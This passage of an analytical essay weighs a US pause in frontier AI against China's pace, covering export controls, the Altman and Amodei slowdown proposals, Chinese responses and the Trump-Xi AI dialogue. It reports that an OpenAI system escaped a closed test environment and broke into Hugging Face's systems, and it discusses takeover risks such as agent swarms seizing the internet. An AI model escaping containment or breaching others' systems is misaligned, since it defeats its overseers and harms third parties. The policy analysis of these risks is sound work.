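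He also puts the lead at one to two years, which is longer than the gap of several months that analysts find between released models. The difference hardly matters for rules that cause only a few days' delay. His reply works well against people who cite China to oppose disclosure and testing, but Johnson isn't clearly one of them, since he told reporters that AI needed independent auditors and transparency. The reply doesn't answer Johnson's objection to a moratorium, because delay is all a moratorium does.

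### What a pause would cost

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what a unilateral pause would do:

Remaining lead = L − P × s

L is the lead in months, P is the length of the pause in months, and s is the follower's speed during the pause as a share of its normal speed. The numbers in the table are illustrative, not forecasts.

| Lead before the pause (L) | Length of the pause (P) | Follower's speed (s) | Remaining lead |
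|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3 months | 1 | 5 months |
| 8 months | 3 months | 0.5 | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.5 | none |
| 3 months | 6 months | 1 | −3 months: the former leader is now behind |

A follower that learns from the leader's releases slows down when the releases stop, which is why s may be less than 1. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Bessent told Congress that Chinese companies distil American closed models, whose parameters are not public. Alexander thinks that most advances in one country quickly reach the other. But Chinese researchers also make their own discoveries, so s would not fall to zero.

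The value would probably stay close to 1 at first, because a follower several months behind could still learn from existing American models and papers, and would slow only as it used them up. The more hopeful value of 0.5 therefore suits a long pause better than a short one. The value could exceed 1 if Beijing used the pause to invest more, or if Washington sold China more chips.

If the United States pauses, China catches up when the length of the pause equals the American lead divided by China's speed relative to its normal pace. Bessent said in April 2026 that American AI was only three to six months ahead, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). With that lead, the six-month pause that Schmidt opposed in 2023 would leave China between level and three months ahead if it continued at normal speed. If China moved at half speed, the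 United States would keep at most three months of its lead. A one-month pause would shorten the lead by a month or less at either speed. If Trump is right that America leads "by a lot", it could pause for longer than Bessent's figure implies before China caught up.

The formula treats every month as equal, which favours pausing late. Altman told the Senate that the time needed to improve an AI model keeps shrinking. If that continues, gaining or losing a month will matter more later on. The formula also leaves out what the leader does while it waits. A company that stopped training larger models could still improve its security, study the models it has and install more chips, and might then advance faster than before.

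### If export controls are weak

Altman's doubt about export controls makes a unilateral pause look riskier. If the controls do little, China's developers can keep working at close to full speed with American chips, their own or both, and a pause uses up the lead faster. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have planned for this problem. He urged AI companies to slow down but also asked the US government to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation, Qi reported. In the formula, those measures would increase L and reduce s. Even so, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too.

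Chip sales could affect the race far more than safety rules. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington also allowed the advanced chip sales then under discussion, the advantage would fall to about twofold. By the conversion used for safety rules, going from a tenfold to a twofold advantage would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Alexander points out that David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had opposed safety regulation while working to loosen the chip rules. Anyone concerned mainly with the lead over China should care more about restricting chip sales than about blocking safety rules.

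But weak export controls are a reason to negotiate a mutual pause as well as a reason not to pause alone. If the United States cannot stop China from reaching the frontier, refusing to pause only delays the day when both countries have dangerous systems, and pausing alone would not prevent it either. People who cite weak controls to argue against slowing down usually conclude only that the United States should not pause alone.

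Alexander says most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. He quotes the campaign group PauseAI, which he considers the most extreme on the issue, as asking primarily for "an international pause, enforced by a treaty" that China would also have to sign. Even if China would not stop on its own, that is no objection to a treaty, which would give it a reason to stop.

The harder objection is that a treaty would be difficult to enforce. A developer could try to cheat with the workarounds that Chinese companies have used against export controls, such as renting chips abroad. Alexander expects safety advocates to demand chips that report their location. These would help against both smuggling and cheating, but inspectors would still need a way to monitor the chips that China makes itself.

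## Would China slow down? Altman's proposal and Beijing's answers

A mutual pause would require both governments to agree and a way to detect cheating. In September 2026, thirteen months after telling reporters he was worried about China, Altman called for Washington and Beijing to agree on safety rules for AI. Chinese officials and experts have attacked American proposals to slow down, mostly those of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but Beijing has agreed to talks on AI risks. Washington hasn't offered a slowdown that both sides could verify, and Beijing hasn't said whether it would accept one.

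### How Altman came to favour a slower pace

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Altman called this the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has also paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards.

On 2 September, at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina, Altman said he suspected that AI companies would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. He was predicting a slower pace rather than asking for one. In the same Axios interview, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, he also promised "much, much, much more capable models" soon.

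Altman brought China into the discussion nine days later. In *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, Ma (2026) reports Altman's view that the two presidents would earn the prize together for a deal that "should be easy to agree to" and might fit on one page. Both countries would accept rules on development, testing, monitoring and alignment, and would have to meet them "before anyone proceeds". Both governments, or an international body, would then check that neither side broke the rules or gained too much power.

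Altman acknowledged that each country fears the other will be first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought neither should risk losing control of AI to win. Asked whether it would be enough to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, he said probably not.

On 13 September, the day after Amodei published his own call for a slowdown, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would welcome a slower pace so that AI's capabilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring". ABC News reported that he wanted federal safety requirements and liked the idea of independent auditors, but said companies could start work without waiting for legislation or an antitrust exemption. He also wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*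 (2026) quotes the line in a passage about competition with China. He may have been rejecting the argument that a Chinese threat justifies any speed, or he may have been thinking only of rivalry among American companies.

By November he was discussing limits on AI's capability as well as its pace. Early in the month he said human control must constrain superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). On 30 November he and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. In a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026),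 Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow". He wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

### What he did not propose

Altman has not called for a general halt. OpenAI's 30 November post, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and says countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. In the Fortune interview, he said he wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while competing for technological leadership. That is compatible with his 2024 and 2025 appeals for American-led AI. He would let development continue as fast as safety work allows, so his slowdown has no fixed length, and nobody can calculate how much of its lead America would lose.

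The proposed ceiling is also hard to define. Altman told Axios that models were already "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", so a limit relative to people can't mean that AI must never beat them at anything. Governments would need to agree on how to measure overall ability before they could enforce a limit on it. The one-page deal might be easy to sign because two governments can endorse "testing" without agreeing on which tests a model must pass, but that would also make it hard to apply.

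### Amodei's plan and its chip controls

Chinese critics have focused on Amodei, whose essay of 12 September asked companies to advance their models more slowly. He warned that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. According to *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown* (Forlini, 2026), he wanted Washington and Beijing to agree on a "speed limit", or at least to promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

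In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter chip controls, including a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He believed such measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes this passage with disapproval. Yet Amodei also wrote that pacing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation.

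The Chinese objection to this combination is strong. Suppose both countries stop training larger models for six months. Companies in both can keep installing chips, but only the American ones can freely buy Nvidia's best. When training resumes, the United States has a larger compute advantage than before, even though both sides kept the agreement. Lizzi Lee, a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, asked in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026): if Washington wants cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

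Amodei could reply that a large lead makes it safe for America to slow down. That may persuade Americans, but it gives Beijing little reason to join. Altman's deal is less open to this objection because its terms, as he described them to Fortune, include no chip restrictions and would stop either country from becoming far more powerful than the other. By October he was also calling chip controls outdated.

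### What the Chinese government said

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to several chief executives, and mentions that Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei. Forlini counts Guo's reply as evidence that Xi had rejected a slowdown, but Guo criticised the way Americans had raised the subject without saying that China would refuse to slow down.

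Some coverage wrongly reported a second official reply to Amodei's essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, wrote that China's commerce ministry had called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The ministry made that accusation on 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, in response to a warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency about "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese companies, as 尹 (2026) reported in *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断*.

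The commerce ministry's statement is still useful evidence of how Beijing sees American policy. The ministry accused Washington of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. It also said that the industry was at a stage when new risks kept emerging, that the two presidents had already agreed to government talks on AI, and that China wanted "constructive and professional" discussions on an equal footing. These remarks suggest that officials had not ruled out common limits.

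The harshest language came from the state-run Global Times, which called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and a "Cold War playbook" in a 13 September editorial, ABC News reported. The paper's editorials are some indication of official opinion because it is state-run, but they don't commit the government to anything.

### What Chinese experts said

Experts quoted in the Chinese press mostly distrusted American motives. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, found it contradictory for Amodei to ask for China's cooperation while seeking to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic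 infrastructure" and raises its value.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing for possible stock market listings, so it is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive behind their warnings. The danger could still be real even if the companies profit from warning about it.

Qi quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as predicting that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. He had earlier called for 60 days. Altman said OpenAI had also slowed its internal development, at a real competitive disadvantage. These steps are evidence against Ma's prediction, though they are short, and outsiders can't easily check what a company does with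 its unreleased models.

Two days later, Chinese experts answered at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said, "Development is paramount." International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) notes that he sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. The position gives him access to policymakers, but he was not announcing policy.

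Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays reporting from the South China Morning Post. Those are close to the systems that Altman and Amodei fear most. But Gao would restrict only those systems, whereas the Americans want to slow all frontier development until safety work catches up.

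Gao's approach depends on recognising a dangerous system in time. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who chaired the session, cautioned that companies building leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that covers only dangerous systems may take effect too late, and developers would need to test more widely and move more slowly before a model crossed those limits.

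Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He cited civil aviation as an industry that innovates under strict safety rules. The comparison supports Altman's position more than Gong's, because aviation authorities certify a new airliner before it carries passengers, regardless of market demand.

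### The limits China already accepts

Beijing regulates AI, and some of its stated concerns match American ones. In September 2026 China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cybersecurity threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement. The researcher Gabriel Wagner saw "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei and the Chinese government, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks.

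China has required companies to register certain algorithms since 2022. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that this year regulators had shifted their focus from what AI says to what it does. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

This shows that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously enough to write them down, but not that they would slow development to avoid them. A framework can list recursive self-improvement as a risk without requiring any company to stop before reaching it, and China's latest Five-Year Plan makes putting AI to use a main development strategy. Local governments offer AI businesses funding and cheaper rent. Wang doubted that either country was ready for a real loss of control.

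### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September. The White House announced afterwards that they had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange planned for November. This is the best documented result of their talks, because the White House published it in a fact sheet and the Chinese commerce ministry had already confirmed the agreement to talk. The US also announced a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026).

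Little seems to have followed. In early December, Kanchwala described the status of both arrangements as unclear. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng apparently held no follow-up meeting on AI at November's Apec summit in Shenzhen. Gong urged the two governments to align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which incidents to report, which suggests they had not yet done so.

The two presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had used the same phrase when he opened the September summit, so its use in November is not evidence of a new concession.

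Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks, so the claim rests on the American account alone (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). Even if both sides confirmed the agreement, it would govern how armies use AI and would not slow the development of new models.

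On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but by November he was talking about joint guardrails. Neither leader has publicly proposed a limit on training, a common test or a system of inspection.

### Would Beijing accept a mutual slowdown?

Most analysts doubted in September that an agreement was near. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because Beijing regarded AI as a "core sovereignty capability". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Forlini that Xi saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power and would not ask America's permission to speed up or slow down. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing with each other.

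Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA was slightly more hopeful. He thought that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety", but that an agreement was still "a long way" off. The governments had not settled what role the state should play, which models to test or how to test them, all of which Altman's one-page deal would have to specify.

Su and Chen were judging a slowdown on American terms, the only kind anyone has proposed to China. Beijing might respond differently to an offer that bound both countries and included inspections, particularly if the offer relaxed chip controls or at least kept them from widening the gap during a pause. Beijing might still refuse, because inspectors would need access to Chinese data centres and chip factories.

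China's incentives depend partly on its goal. Scott Alexander says China means to be a fast follower and win by applying AI, which fits the Five-Year Plan's emphasis on using AI. If he is right, a limit on the most advanced models would hurt China fairly little, because Chinese companies could keep deploying the models they have. But a close follower gains even more if the leader slows down alone, so Beijing would have little reason to accept limits of its own if it expected American companies to slow down anyway.
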